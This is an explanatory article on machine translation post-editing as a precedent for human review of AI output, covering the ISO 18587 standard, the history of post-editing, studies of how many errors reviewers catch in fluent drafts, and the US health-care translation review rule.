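# Machine translation post-editing as a precedent for human review of AI output

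## Post-editing and its use as a precedent

Machine translation post-editing, or post-editing, means checking a machine translation against the original text and correcting it. Professional translators do this work for agencies, companies and public bodies. The idea dates from 1950, and the practice became common in the translation industry during the 2010s. It is relevant outside translation because many other workplaces now ask people to review what AI systems write, sometimes to comply with the law, and few of them know how well such review works. Translation researchers have studied that question for years.

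The source text is the original, and the draft is the machine's output before a person edits it. Translation software shows both in segments, which are usually single sentences. Suppose a German leaflet contains the sentence *Sie dürfen diese Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen einnehmen*, and the draft is "You need not take these tablets before meals." The draft is good English, but the German sentence is a prohibition. The post-editor changes the draft to "You must not take these tablets before meals."

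The mistake in the draft is an accuracy error, a departure from the meaning of the source. Someone who reads only the English cannot detect it, because the wrong sentence is as grammatical and plausible as the right one. A fluency error is a fault of grammar or style that is visible in the translation alone. If the draft had read "You must not before meals take these tablets", any competent reader of English would have noticed the error and could have corrected it without knowing German.

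### ISO 18587

The International Organization for Standardization's *Translation services* (2017), known in the trade as ISO 18587, provides the reference definitions of two levels of post-editing. Full post-editing aims at a text "comparable to a product obtained by human translation". Light post-editing aims at "a merely comprehensible text" and makes no attempt to match a human translator. A light post-editor could leave the clumsy word order about the tablets alone. Even a light post-editor ought to catch "You need not", because ISO names checking accuracy as a purpose of post-editing in general, although on a literal reading of the definition the phrase could stay because it is comprehensible. The standard's requirements apply only to full post-editing; light post-editing has a purely informative annex.

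Post-editing is easy to confuse with revision, the translators' word for checking a finished translation against its source, because both involve reading two texts side by side. But when a reviser checks a human translation, the translator has already read the source, understood it and written down what it means. A post-editor is often the first person to do any of that. Revision can also follow post-editing, and the reviser is then a second reader, someone who checks a text that a first reviewer has already corrected.

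ISO has not yet replaced the 2017 edition, though a successor is well advanced. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an article for a British association of translation companies, writes that ISO reviewed the standard in 2022 and left it unchanged. But national experts began a revision in October 2023 and expected to publish it in October 2026. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue still listed the 2017 edition as published and marked it for revision. DIN, the German standards body, then released the new text as a draft, *Translation services* (2026), and took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November, past the planned October publication date.

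The draft's new title replaces "machine translation output" with "non-human translation output" to include generative AI. Crossley had reported that the experts dropped this change because ISO's rules would have required them to withdraw the standard and start again, but they evidently found a way to make it. DIN lists annexes on large language models, on how to judge whether a text is suitable for post-editing, and on quality estimation (software that predicts how good a translation is, or where its errors are, without a reference translation). According to Crossley, the revision keeps the distinction between light and full post-editing, and the customer's specifications guide the choice between them.

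### History

Erwin Reifler, who taught Chinese at the University of Washington, made the first proposals for post-editing in early 1950, according to Hutchins (1997), a historian of machine translation. Researchers at the time expected a computer only to substitute words one for one, so a person would have to work through the possible equivalents to make the output readable. Reifler (1952), in *Mechanical Translation with a Pre-Editor and Writing for Mechanical Translation*, gave a more fundamental reason for involving people. Because a machine has only the wording, it lacks the situational and specialised knowledge that a human translator can draw on when the wording leaves the meaning open.

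The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reached a similar position in 1951. Nunes Vieira, Alonso and Bywood, in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on post-editing, quote his proposal of a "mixed MT" for texts that demand high accuracy, and his question about which parts of the process should go to "the human partner". By the time of the first machine translation conference, at MIT in June 1952, both men thought human involvement crucial (Hutchins, 1992). However, they did not picture the post-editor as a translator, and Nunes Vieira and colleagues point out that some early articles did not even expect post-editors to know the source language. Part of the appeal of machine translation was avoiding the need for expert translators, who were scarce.

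For decades very little of this reached ordinary translators. Farrell (2023), in *Know thine enemy*, explains that raw output was seldom good enough for the time saved to cover the cost of training and maintaining a system. The exceptions were narrow domains such as weather forecasting. Canada's METEO system, developed in the 1970s, translated forecasts between English and French for Environment Canada from 1982 to 2001. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and the same few sentence patterns, so they are among the easiest texts to translate by machine. Most translators instead adopted translation memories, which store human translations and retrieve them when a similar sentence comes up. Machine translation reached them later, largely as an extra feature of the same programs.

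The kind of system behind the draft has changed since then, and the typical errors have changed with it.

- Statistical systems assembled translations from words and phrases that were frequent in large collections of existing translations. Their errors, like those of the rule-based systems before them, were mostly plain to see, and Farrell recalls output that made virtually no sense at all.
- Neural systems, which learn to translate whole sentences by training an artificial neural network on examples, spread from about 2016. They often produce faultless grammar, so that an error is more likely to be a fluent sentence that does not quite mean what the source means.
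- Large language models, the general text generators behind products such as ChatGPT, can translate as well and write at least as smoothly. They share the neural systems' fluent mistranslations and can in addition invent plausible statements that are false.

In *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a marketing translator says that AI errors are harder to detect, especially for people who are not language professionals.

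### Present scale

The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), a yearly poll of translation companies, freelancers, in-house language departments and universities, gives the best figures on use. ELIS (2025) found machine translation in 50% of language companies' projects, up ten percentage points from the year before, and in 54% of independent professionals' projects. Language companies put their use of AI, which the survey counts separately, at 34%. Of the independents, 69% used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58%, while the share of their projects that clients had already machine-translated stayed at 24%. Public bodies vary widely. Post-editing made up 16% of the work that language departments outsourced, but only 2% at national agencies.

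These figures are respondents' own estimates, and they measure the use of machine translation rather than post-editing. How much of that use counts as post-editing depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, from the trade news and research firm Slator, reports that 90 to 98% of machine translation and language model users do some post-editing. Farrell asked translators a narrower question and found that just over 53% sometimes or often accepted post-editing assignments, but fewer than 19% of those who used machine translation in any way chose to post-edit when they could decide how to work. The rest preferred to consult it in other ways, such as for ideas or as a sophisticated dictionary. Review of a complete machine draft is therefore common in translation, but much of it happens because a client asked for it.

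### How old the precedent is

Bowker, Nurminen and Sánchez-Gijón (2025) note in *Translation technologies for professionals within and beyond the language industries* that machine translation attracted little attention outside research for much of its 75 years and has been widely deployed only in the past decade. These dates do not quite support calling post-editing the longest-running large case of professionals checking machine output.

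That date may be slightly too late for the industry itself. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites a 2014 market report by the industry group TAUS in which 38.63% of respondents had machine translation in their workflow before neural systems arrived. It adds that regular use began with statistical systems for some language pairs. (The TAUS and ELIS percentages come from different questions and do not form one series.) ISO registered its post-editing project in 2012, which also suggests that the practice was established by then.

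Post-editing is more than seventy years old as an idea, about forty years old as a routine in a few institutions, and ten to fifteen years old as a mass occupation. Other professions have comparably long records. Doctors, for example, have confirmed or corrected computer readings of electrocardiograms for decades, so the record does not support calling post-editing the longest-running precedent. Its strengths as a precedent are that it is large, well documented, and deals with material closer to what language models now produce than a heart trace is.

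### What any transfer depends on

Whether a finding about post-editors applies to people who review other AI output depends on how far the other setting shares four features of translation.

One is the source text, which settles, within limits, what the draft ought to mean. A post-editor who doubts "You need not" can check the German. The source has become more important as machine translation has improved. Researchers have tried monolingual post-editing, in which a reviewer sees only the translation, and Nunes Vieira and colleagues mention some positive results, but Farrell thinks neural systems have made this unworkable. When errors were visible in the translation, a reader without the source language could find most of them, though not always repair them. A fluent mistranslation gives such a reader no sign that anything is wrong. A reviewer of AI output who has nothing equivalent to a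 source text is in the same position as the monolingual post-editor.

The reviewer's training also matters, and practice has moved far from the plans of the 1950s. ISO 18587 requires post-editors to have formal translation training, professional experience or both. University courses have followed. *Competence Framework 2026* (Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues, 2026), the reference document for the European Master's in Translation network, includes post-editing and the evaluation of machine output among the skills translators now need. Surveys summarised by Bowker and colleagues show a quite different picture among people outside the profession who use machine translation at work. Among 101 Greek lawyers, about a third used it, quality control consisted mainly of correcting one's own text, and few knew of post-editing as a concept. At 13 Andalusian food and farming businesses, staff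 with no training in translation did most of the translating, usually with free online tools. Many organisations that set up review of AI output will have reviewers more like these than like professional post-editors, so results from professionals may overstate how well those reviewers will do.

Translation researchers also routinely measure post-editing. They can give several people the same source text, record how long they take, what they change and where they look, and count the errors in the result. In a study described by Nunes Vieira and colleagues, Jia, Carl and Wang had translation students work from English into Chinese both from scratch and from neural machine translation drafts. The finished texts were equally fluent and accurate, but post-editing was significantly faster only for specialised texts. This design is easy to repeat with another system or language pair, and researchers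 have done so many times.

This record has two weaknesses, which are that many of the participants are students, as they were in that study, and that the experiments are short. Farrell knows of none that tests whether translators can sustain the higher speed over the long term, and one respondent to his survey called the work soul-destroying. The evidence on how well post-editors perform also comes mostly from researchers. In the ELIS figures, only 16% of language companies said they used quality evaluation tools, down from 28% the year before, compared with 62% of independent professionals. A translation company is therefore not necessarily a model of how to monitor review.

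Machine translation drafts have improved enormously while the reviewer's task has stayed nearly the same, and this is the feature of post-editing that is hardest to find elsewhere. ISO confined its 2017 standard to the human part of the work because translation systems were changing too fast to standardise. The scope of the new version, in BSI's *Translation services. Post-editing of non-human translation output. Requirements*, also leaves out the nature and functioning of the systems. A post-editor in 2026 still compares a draft with its source and corrects it, even though the draft may come from a language model. Because the task has changed so little, researchers can compare how people review drafts from different generations of machine. Masaru Yamada, for instance, studied students who post-edited statistical and neural drafts. The finished texts contained fewer errors when they began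 as neural drafts, although the students' catch rate (the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer successfully corrects) was lower on the neural drafts.

The task has changed somewhat, as some newer programs adjust their suggestions while the translator types. Lilt, which makes one of these programs, advertises it as a replacement for post-editing. Nunes Vieira and colleagues prefer to call this a new sort of post-editing, because a person is still editing a machine's suggestions. The distinction matters for comparisons over time, because a translator who steers the machine sentence by sentence has partly written the draft instead of receiving it complete, as a reviewer does. The older arrangement, in which a person checks a finished draft, most resembles human review of AI output elsewhere.

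## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, translation researchers first have experts check the draft against the source text and list the draft's errors. They need this list because a finished text may have no errors only because the draft had none. Reviewers then work on the draft as they normally would. Afterwards, the experts classify what happened to each listed error in each finished text, along with every other change the reviewer made.

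Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, used a scheme of this kind called MTPEAS, which researchers at UCLouvain in Belgium designed for assessing students' post-editing. It has four classes for places where the draft is wrong. Take again the leaflet with the draft "You need not take these tablets before meals", where the German forbids it:

- A successful edit removes the error: "You must not take these tablets before meals."
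- An incomplete edit removes part of it. "You should not take these tablets" turns a prohibition into advice.
- An unsuccessful edit changes the words and keeps the error: "You do not have to take these tablets."
- A missing edit means that the reviewer left the error alone.

When a reviewer edits a correct part of the draft, the edit can improve the text, make no difference or introduce an error, such as changing "before meals" to "with meals".

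Two catch rates must both count only the errors that reviewers corrected successfully to be comparable, because counting every error they edited would give a higher figure. A catch rate also comes out too high if the experts' list of errors omits a subtle one that the reviewers missed too. For this reason, Scourneau and De Faria Pires had two experienced translators mark the drafts separately and then agree on one list.

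With N errors in the draft and a catch rate of c, the number that survive review is

remaining errors = N(1 − c)

If a draft has 20 errors and a reviewer catches 70% of them, 6 remain in the text. Readers are affected by the remaining errors, while people who manage reviewers tend to look at the catch rate, and one measure can improve while the other gets worse.

### A lower catch rate and a better text

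Yamada's *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* compares how many errors two groups of students corrected in Japanese machine translations of the same 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. In 2014, 43 students in Japan post-edited a draft from Google's statistical system. In 2017, 28 other students post-edited a draft from Google's new neural system. The statistical draft had 31 major errors, and students corrected 77.7% of them on average, leaving 6.9. The neural draft had 10, and students corrected 68% on average, leaving 3.2. The catch rate was almost ten points lower with the neural draft, but fewer than half as many errors remained.

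Both systems are long obsolete, and the experiment was modest. The students were majoring in English, not translation, and had spent two or three class sessions on post-editing. The experiment used two separate cohorts and only one text, and Yamada scored only the major errors. (Minor ones rose from 12 to 17.) With ten major errors in the neural draft, each was worth ten points of a student's score. Individual students ranged from 41% to 93% on the statistical draft and from 40% to 90% on the neural one, and Yamada concludes that the difference between the two averages was not significant. The fall in the catch rate is therefore uncertain, but the fall in remaining errors is better supported because the neural draft had so few major errors to begin with.

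The formula gives the condition for a better draft to produce a better final text. If the old draft has N₁ errors and a catch rate of c₁, and the new one N₂ and c₂, the new draft wins when

N₂(1 − c₂) < N₁(1 − c₁)

If a draft has fewer errors to begin with, fewer will remain after review only if the share that reviewers fail to correct grows by a smaller factor than the number of errors shrinks. In Yamada's study, the number of errors shrank by a factor of 3.1, while the uncorrected share grew only from 22% to 32%. The catch rate could have dropped to about 31% before the students left as many errors as they had in the statistical draft.

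Few system changes bring such a large improvement. Suppose a new system makes 20% fewer errors, and reviewers caught 70% of the old system's errors. If their catch rate falls to 62.5%, as many errors will get past review as before. If they caught 90% before, a fall to 87.5% has the same effect. A modest improvement in the system can therefore be cancelled by a smaller drop in the catch rate when reviewers are better to begin with.

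*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 15 professionals post-edited English–Czech drafts from 13 machine systems and 17 other professionals marked the errors they found in the results. Across the systems, there was no significant relation between the quality of the draft, measured by its similarity to a human translation, and the severity of the errors in the post-edited text, although most buyers of translation software would expect one. Most of the systems were close to one another in quality. Post-editing itself clearly reduced errors. One system's output had an average error severity of 0.83 per sentence when unedited and 0.28 after post-editing.

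### An idiomatic draft from a language model

Scourneau and De Faria Pires studied the question with a language model, GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. In September 2025 they had it translate a 594-word British editorial on the future of the European Union into French twice, once with a prompt that only asked for a translation and once with a prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French expressions and no constructions copied from English. Twelve master's students, all native French speakers with little training in post-editing, then had 110 minutes to correct one of the two drafts, with six students assigned to each.

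The experts found 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the idiomatic one. On the plain draft the students left 49.2% of the errors untouched, and on the idiomatic draft 70.8%. The share they fully corrected was 30.6% on the plain draft and 15.2% on the idiomatic one. (The second figure should be about 15.6%, because the published average enters a student who fixed 6 of 24 errors at 19.4% instead of 25%.)

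The idiomatic draft led to a worse text by one count and a slightly better one by another. Untouched errors rose from about 15.3 per text to 17.0, but errors that the students did not fully fix, which the formula counts, fell from about 21.5 to 20.3. The idiomatic draft needed a catch rate of only about 10% to do better on that second count, and the students reached 15.6%. A difference of about one error per text between groups of six is close to a tie. The two experts also thought some of the errors in the idiomatic draft were more serious, which a plain count ignores. For real decisions, it is better to calculate the formula separately for serious and trivial errors.

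### Why fluent drafts hide errors

Fluent output lacks the odd phrases that would otherwise prompt a reviewer to check the source. The reviewer then has to compare the two texts line by line, including the lines that seem fine. This is slow, and reviewers often neglect it.

One of the French errors shows how this happens. The editorial speaks of a war "that has horrified European populations". The plain draft had *populations européennes*. The idiomatic one had *a profondément choqué les opinions publiques*, roughly "has deeply shocked public opinion", which is better French but drops the word "European". Three of the six students did not put "European" back. In Yamada's passage, the head of Apple "turned to NeXT Computer", meaning he went to that company for help, but the neural draft mistranslated this as him moving to a job there. The Japanese read naturally, and most students did not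 correct the error. That sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors the students failed to correct, and they edited it less than the average sentence.

Another reason, according to Yamada, is that the two drafts contained different kinds of errors. The statistical draft was full of untranslated words, wrong particles and broken syntax, which are easy to spot. The neural draft's errors were distributed much like those the students made when translating by themselves, with distortions of meaning the largest group. Students who do not know that "turn to" can mean "ask for help" will mistranslate it themselves and will also accept the machine's mistranslation. Review helps most when the reviewer and the machine have different weaknesses, and neural systems made those weaknesses more alike.

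There are other explanations for the low catch rates on fluent drafts.

Scourneau and De Faria Pires suspect that their students trusted the output too much because they had done so little post-editing. Inexperience may well explain why both groups did badly, but it does not easily explain the gap between them, since the students came from the same class and the researchers assigned the drafts at random.

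The students may have paid less attention to the idiomatic draft because it needed less rewriting, which may have made the work duller. They made about 129 changes to it, compared with about 215 to the other draft. But they would also be expected to make fewer changes if the errors were harder to see. Comparing how many obvious errors they missed in each draft could help separate the two explanations, because a bored reviewer should miss more of those as well, whereas fluency should mainly hide errors of meaning. Scourneau and De Faria Pires did not break down the misses in this way.

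As a machine improves, the errors that are easy to catch may disappear first. The average catch rate then falls even if reviewers work exactly as before. Yamada's data show signs of this. The two sentences that gave students the most trouble in 2014 were also the worst in 2017, while two other troublesome sentences had become unproblematic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the statistical draft had also contained all ten neural errors, and that students had caught 68% of them there. A catch rate of 82% on the other 21 errors would then account for the whole difference between the cohorts.

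In the French data, students in both groups fully fixed roughly six in ten of the errors they tried to correct. This partial check suggests that the errors in the idiomatic draft were no harder to fix once a student had noticed them, and that nearly all of the difference between the groups came from how many errors they noticed.

With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance. Comparing each student who had the idiomatic draft with each who had the plain one gives 36 pairs, and in 31 of them the student with the idiomatic draft missed a larger share of the errors. A rank test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is suggestive, but a somewhat unlucky assignment of students to drafts could have produced the same result.

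### Data from working reviewers

Comparing different kinds of error in the same texts gives better evidence on fluency, because the reviewers' experience and attention are the same for each kind. Comparin and Mendes (2017), in *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, did this at Unbabel, a company that sells machine translation corrected by an online community of human translators. They marked errors in English–Italian customer service emails and travel descriptions before and after the first round of editing. The total fell 85%, from 1,104 to 170. Fluency errors fell 90.2%, from 848 to 83, but accuracy errors fell only 76.7%, from 236 to 55. Errors in word order and sentence structure almost disappeared, but 37 of 165 wrong word choices remained.

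Yamada treats the 85% as a professional standard, but the figure can't support that. It is a net reduction in errors, not a catch rate, because the second count includes any errors the editors introduced. One annotator marked the errors, and the software allowed only one per word, so correcting a serious error could reveal a lesser one that hadn't been counted. Terminology errors, for instance, rose from 0 to 14. Comparin and Mendes do not say how many of the editors were professional translators. More than three quarters of the errors in these drafts were fluency errors, so the overall figure would probably have been lower on a modern draft. At the separate reduction rates for fluency and accuracy errors, a draft with equal numbers of both would have shown a reduction of about 83%, and one with only accuracy errors about 77%.

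Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how well subject specialists and people with a translation background correct machine translations. Three commercial systems translated English abstracts of papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, into French. Sixteen specialists in the field and four people with a translation background then post-edited the drafts. On the 24 drafts that both groups edited, the specialists correctly fixed 255 of 353 errors (72%) and left 68 untouched. The translation group correctly fixed 194 of 358 (54%) and left 131 untouched.

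These results are weak evidence that specialists make better post-editors than translators do. The translators' group included students and teachers, and Minder and colleagues encouraged the specialists to edit abstracts of their own papers, whose meaning they already knew. Specialists also have an obvious advantage with terminology, which accounted for 36% to 46% of the errors in the drafts, depending on the system, but the translators' group produced texts that were more faithful to the meaning of the source. Experience therefore seems to help people catch the errors it has taught them to recognise, so an organisation that wants to predict its own catch rate needs to know which errors its drafts contain. DeepL's raw output scored highest, but the post-edited versions of Systran's output were better than those of DeepL's, so here too the best draft did not lead to the best result.

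Professional post-editors also leave some corrections incomplete. In *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) studied English–German texts from the European Commission's translation service. When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or a point of style, the second reader was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. They give no catch rates, but the pattern is a reason to count incomplete edits separately from successful ones, because a log that records only whether someone changed the sentence would count both as successes.

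People who translate without a draft make errors too, so zero errors is the wrong standard for any of these results. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, mixed sentences by professional translators with machine output from a system trained for one insurance company. They told ten of the company's own translators that all of it came from a machine. The four who worked on the German–French text flagged missing content in 14 of 237 human sentences and 12 of 238 machine sentences. Human and machine sentences did not differ significantly in omissions, terminology or typography in any of the three language pairs. However, the study did not ask about mistranslations, which are the errors hardest to notice in a fluent draft. The fair way to judge a review process is to compare the number of errors left after review with the number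 in work done without the machine, and an organisation can measure both in the same way.

### Errors that reviewers introduce

The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers add. If they add I errors, the finished text has N(1 − c) + I errors, and review makes the text worse whenever I is greater than Nc, the number of errors it removes.

In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas had 20 Spanish undergraduates use ChatGPT-4.5 to translate a 127-word German news item on inflation and then correct the result. Of the 67 errors ChatGPT made, the students corrected 37, left 23 and replaced 7 with a different error. They also made 28 correct passages wrong. For example, one student changed the correct term for consumer prices to "retail prices", and another changed a "first estimate" to a "rough calculation". A further 37 changes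 replaced one correct wording with another.

The students corrected 55% of the 67 errors they started with, but their finished texts still contained 58 errors, almost half of which they had introduced themselves. Some of the new errors were slight, such as writing percentages inconsistently, but the students had spent effort making each of those changes.

These totals come from only 12 of the 20 students. The other eight have no entries, not even for corrected ChatGPT errors. Mihalache and Varela Salinas describe these eight students' work as free of errors but don't explain why no corrections to the ChatGPT drafts were recorded. If those eight drafts had as many errors on average as the other 12 and the students fixed them all, the true catch rate would be about 73%, not 55%.

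The same calculation is possible for the other studies that counted introduced errors. The figures for Scourneau and De Faria Pires are averages per text, and the others are totals.

| Reviewers and draft | Errors in draft | Catch rate | Remaining | Introduced | Errors in final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, plain draft | 31 | 30.6% | 21.5 | 5.5 | 27.0 |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, idiomatic draft | 24 | 15.6% | 20.3 | 3.3 | 23.6 |
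| Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 12 students | 67 | 55% | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Minder and colleagues, subject specialists | 353 | 72% | 98 | 33 | 131 |
| Minder and colleagues, translators' group | 358 | 54% | 164 | 26 | 190 |

The most worrying result is in the second row, where six students spent up to 110 minutes each on the idiomatic draft and the average number of errors fell only from 24 to 23.6. They also made about six other changes per text that the experts counted as improvements. But as drafts get better, reviewers have fewer errors to remove, and the number they introduce won't necessarily fall as fast. A reviewer who changes things out of habit can make a nearly clean draft worse overall, and an organisation that measures only the catch rate won't detect it.

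### Planted errors

Having experts list every error in a draft is expensive, and few organisations will do it regularly. It is cheaper to put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, did this with professional translators working from English into Italian and Dutch. They inserted 13 critical errors by negating statements, reversing the sense of adjectives, changing numbers and corrupting acronyms, and used the same errors in both languages to make the results comparable. They mainly wanted to know whether highlighting suspect words helps, and translators who saw highlights corrected more of the planted errors.

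Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 62.5% of the planted errors and correct 25 real ones in the same texts, there were probably about 25 ÷ 0.625 = 40 real errors, of which about 15 remain. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A misspelt acronym is easier to notice than *opinions publiques*, so a test made up of errors that easy will overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch. The safest errors to plant are ones that the machine made in similar texts and experts later found. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers missed before the text is used.

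Catch rates based on a few dozen planted errors are imprecise. If reviewers catch 20 of 32, the catch rate is 62.5%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 45% to 77%. In the example with 25 corrected errors, the number still in the text could be anywhere from about 7 to about 30. Estimating the catch rate to within ten points either way takes about 90 planted errors, and to within five points about 360. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 78% and 68%, roughly the difference between Yamada's two cohorts, takes about 330 planted errors in each condition.

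Even these numbers hold only if each planted error is an independent trial, and the errors aren't independent if a few reviewers see most of them. Yamada's students ranged from about 40% to 90% on the same text, so testing one reviewer on 32 errors mainly measures that reviewer, and not very precisely. Someone who finds 8 of the 13 errors that Sarti and colleagues planted could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 36% and 82%. Pooled results from many reviewers can show whether a review process works, but ranking individuals on a dozen planted errors each would mostly reflect luck.

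## Deciding which output to check and to what standard

Because review takes time and misses some errors, an organisation has to decide which texts to review. Buyers of translation can publish the machine draft unchecked, order light post-editing (correction until the text is understandable), order full post-editing (correction until it matches a human translation), or have a translator work from the source text without a draft. *Introduction to translation technology*, on the US government's digital.gov site, recommends the European Commission's machine translation tool for getting the gist of a text and for providing a starting point for a human-quality translation.

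Translating from scratch still makes sense when correcting the machine's draft would take longer, or when the text depends on its style. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT)…*, summarise studies in which only around 30 to 44% of machine-translated sentences from literary texts were free of errors. They also cite work in which machine translation made literary texts less creative, which correcting sentence by sentence may not fix.

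Translators and their clients usually weigh the harm an error could do, how long the text will be used, who will read it and how good the draft is. A wrong dose in a leaflet can injure someone, unlike a wrong adjective in a hotel review. An error in a manual can mislead people for ten years, far longer than one in a chat message that a single person reads in a minute. Colleagues who know the subject will often notice a wrong sentence and ask about it, but a patient probably won't.

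These criteria can conflict. A storm warning is out of date within hours, which would normally justify light post-editing or none, but a mistake in it could kill someone, and so could a delay. A weather service can avoid choosing between speed and careful review by having translators prepare the standard warnings in advance, so that only places and times change.

Part of the decision is arithmetic. Suppose a segment has a probability p of containing a serious error, a reviewer catches a share c of such errors, and each one that gets through costs H. Reading the segment is worthwhile when

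p × c × H > k

where k is the cost of reading it. The quality of the draft determines p, and the other three criteria determine H. Nobody knows H exactly, but a rough figure is often enough to settle the matter.

### A full post-editing brief

*LangMark* (2025) is a collection of 206,983 machine-translated segments corrected by professional linguists, and it includes their brief. The texts were marketing documents, and the linguists needed more than five years' experience. They worked on machine translation only where the translation memory had no match. Where it had a match of at least 75%, they reviewed the match instead.

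The brief asks for accurate meaning, consistent use of approved terminology, correct grammar, a suitable tone and a text that reads as if someone had written it in the target language. It sets out the work in steps:

- Compare the source with the draft and decide quickly which parts are usable.
- Edit where necessary, keeping as much of the draft as possible.
- Look up key terms in the client's reference material, then check spelling and punctuation as for any translation.

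A list of ten typical errors follows, including omissions, additions, wrong word order and damaged formatting tags. It has no entry for ordinary words mistranslated in fluent sentences, although *LangMark* gives examples from the same documents. A Spanish draft translated "our people" with a word for a nation or community, and a German draft translated a business "pitch" as tar. The general requirement for accurate meaning covers such errors, but a reviewer working down the list won't be looking for them. Anyone writing a brief would do better to collect errors from their own drafts and list the most harmful ones first.

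A brief for light post-editing requires accurate meaning but sets no standard for tone or style. It also needs to state what reviewers should leave alone, because many will otherwise polish the text.

### Routing by quality score

Often only a few segments of a long text have problems. Quality estimation software scores each segment, so an organisation can set a threshold and have a reviewer read only the segments that score below it. The organisation should set the threshold by testing the software on texts in which experts have marked the errors, because the same score can indicate different levels of quality in different languages or subjects.

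In an invented example, a draft has 1,000 segments, 40 of which contain one serious error each. The software sends 200 segments to a reviewer, and these contain 28 of the errors. With a catch rate of 0.7, the reviewer corrects 19.6 errors and misses 8.4. Another 12 are in segments that nobody reads, so about 20 errors remain. If the reviewer read all 1,000 segments with the same catch rate, 12 errors would remain. Reviewing only the selected segments therefore removes 70% as many errors as a full review, for a fifth of the reading.

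Whether the other 800 segments are worth reading depends on how much harm an error could do. The reviewer would catch 8.4 of the 12 errors there. At 30 seconds a segment, that takes 400 minutes, or about 48 minutes for each error caught, compared with about 5 minutes in the segments that the software selected. A company that translates hotel reviews would probably stop at 200. A drug manufacturer should read everything, since the harm from a serious error in a leaflet far outweighs 48 minutes of a translator's time. Even then, the reviewer could cancel nearly all the benefit by introducing serious errors in 1% of the 788 segments that had none, which would add about 8 errors.

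The comparison also assumes that reviewers are equally careful however much they read. If reading all 1,000 segments lowered the catch rate to 0.49, full review would leave as many errors as routing.

More seriously, the software may miss the worst errors. If five of the 40 are dangerous, like "need not" for "must not", all five could be among the 12 it misses.

| What the reviewer reads | Segments read | Serious errors remaining | Dangerous errors remaining |
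|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| A random fifth | 200 | 34.4 | 4.3 |
| The software's selection | 200 | 20.4 | 5 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 12 | 1.5 |

The total for routing is the same as before, but all five dangerous errors reach the reader. Even a random selection would have done slightly better on them. How much harm routing removes depends on how errors are weighted. Li and Daems count a critical error as two and a minor one as one. If a dangerous error here counts twice as much as any other serious error, routing still removes 44% of the harm. If it counts a hundred times as much, routing removes less than 4%, while full review removes 70%.

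There are good reasons to expect such misses. One wrong word in an otherwise excellent sentence may barely affect the sentence's score. Software that learns from editors' corrections learns what editors change, and many of those changes are trivial.

*LangMark* illustrates the second problem. It tested how well language models recognise segments that need editing. Recall was the share of the segments linguists changed that the model changed too. Precision was the share of the segments the model changed that linguists had also changed. (If we count serious errors instead, the invented software has a recall of 70% and a precision of 14%.) GPT-4o, an older model, had higher precision and lower recall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often edited segments that needed no change. In this test, a segment "needed editing" if a linguist had changed anything in it, even a capital letter, so a model could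 do well and still miss most of the dangerous errors.

An organisation that uses routing can reduce the risk by sending some segments, such as those with doses, deadlines or negations, to a reviewer whatever their score. It can also have experts read a random sample of the segments that the software passed. The sample needs to be large. If 800 segments contain 12 errors, a sample of 100 has a one in five chance of containing none, and a clean sample would still be compatible with about 22 errors in the 800.

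### The US health-care rule

Some organisations have less choice. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care, and its regulations cover virtually every organisation in the health-care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025). The current rule took effect in July 2024. Its text on translation, in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201), requires human review of a machine translation in any of these cases:

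- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

In each case "the translation must be reviewed by a qualified human translator". The first two conditions concern harm, and the third is a rough guide to where drafts are likely to be bad. The number of readers makes no difference, so discharge instructions for one patient need the same review as a leaflet for thousands.

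On a plain reading, "the translation" means the whole translation, so a hospital couldn't send a translator only the low-scoring segments of a consent form. It could publish translated directions to the car park unchecked, although the rule separately requires language assistance to be accurate.

Slator reported that when the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the requirement, it argued that error rates in the studies it had reviewed were too high for actual use. Systems have improved since then, but the requirement applies however good the system is. That is sensible if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in fluent drafts, because a hospital then can't assume that a better system makes its review more reliable.

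The requirement is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June, HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions stand, and the eCFR text of 20 July 2026 includes the review requirement.

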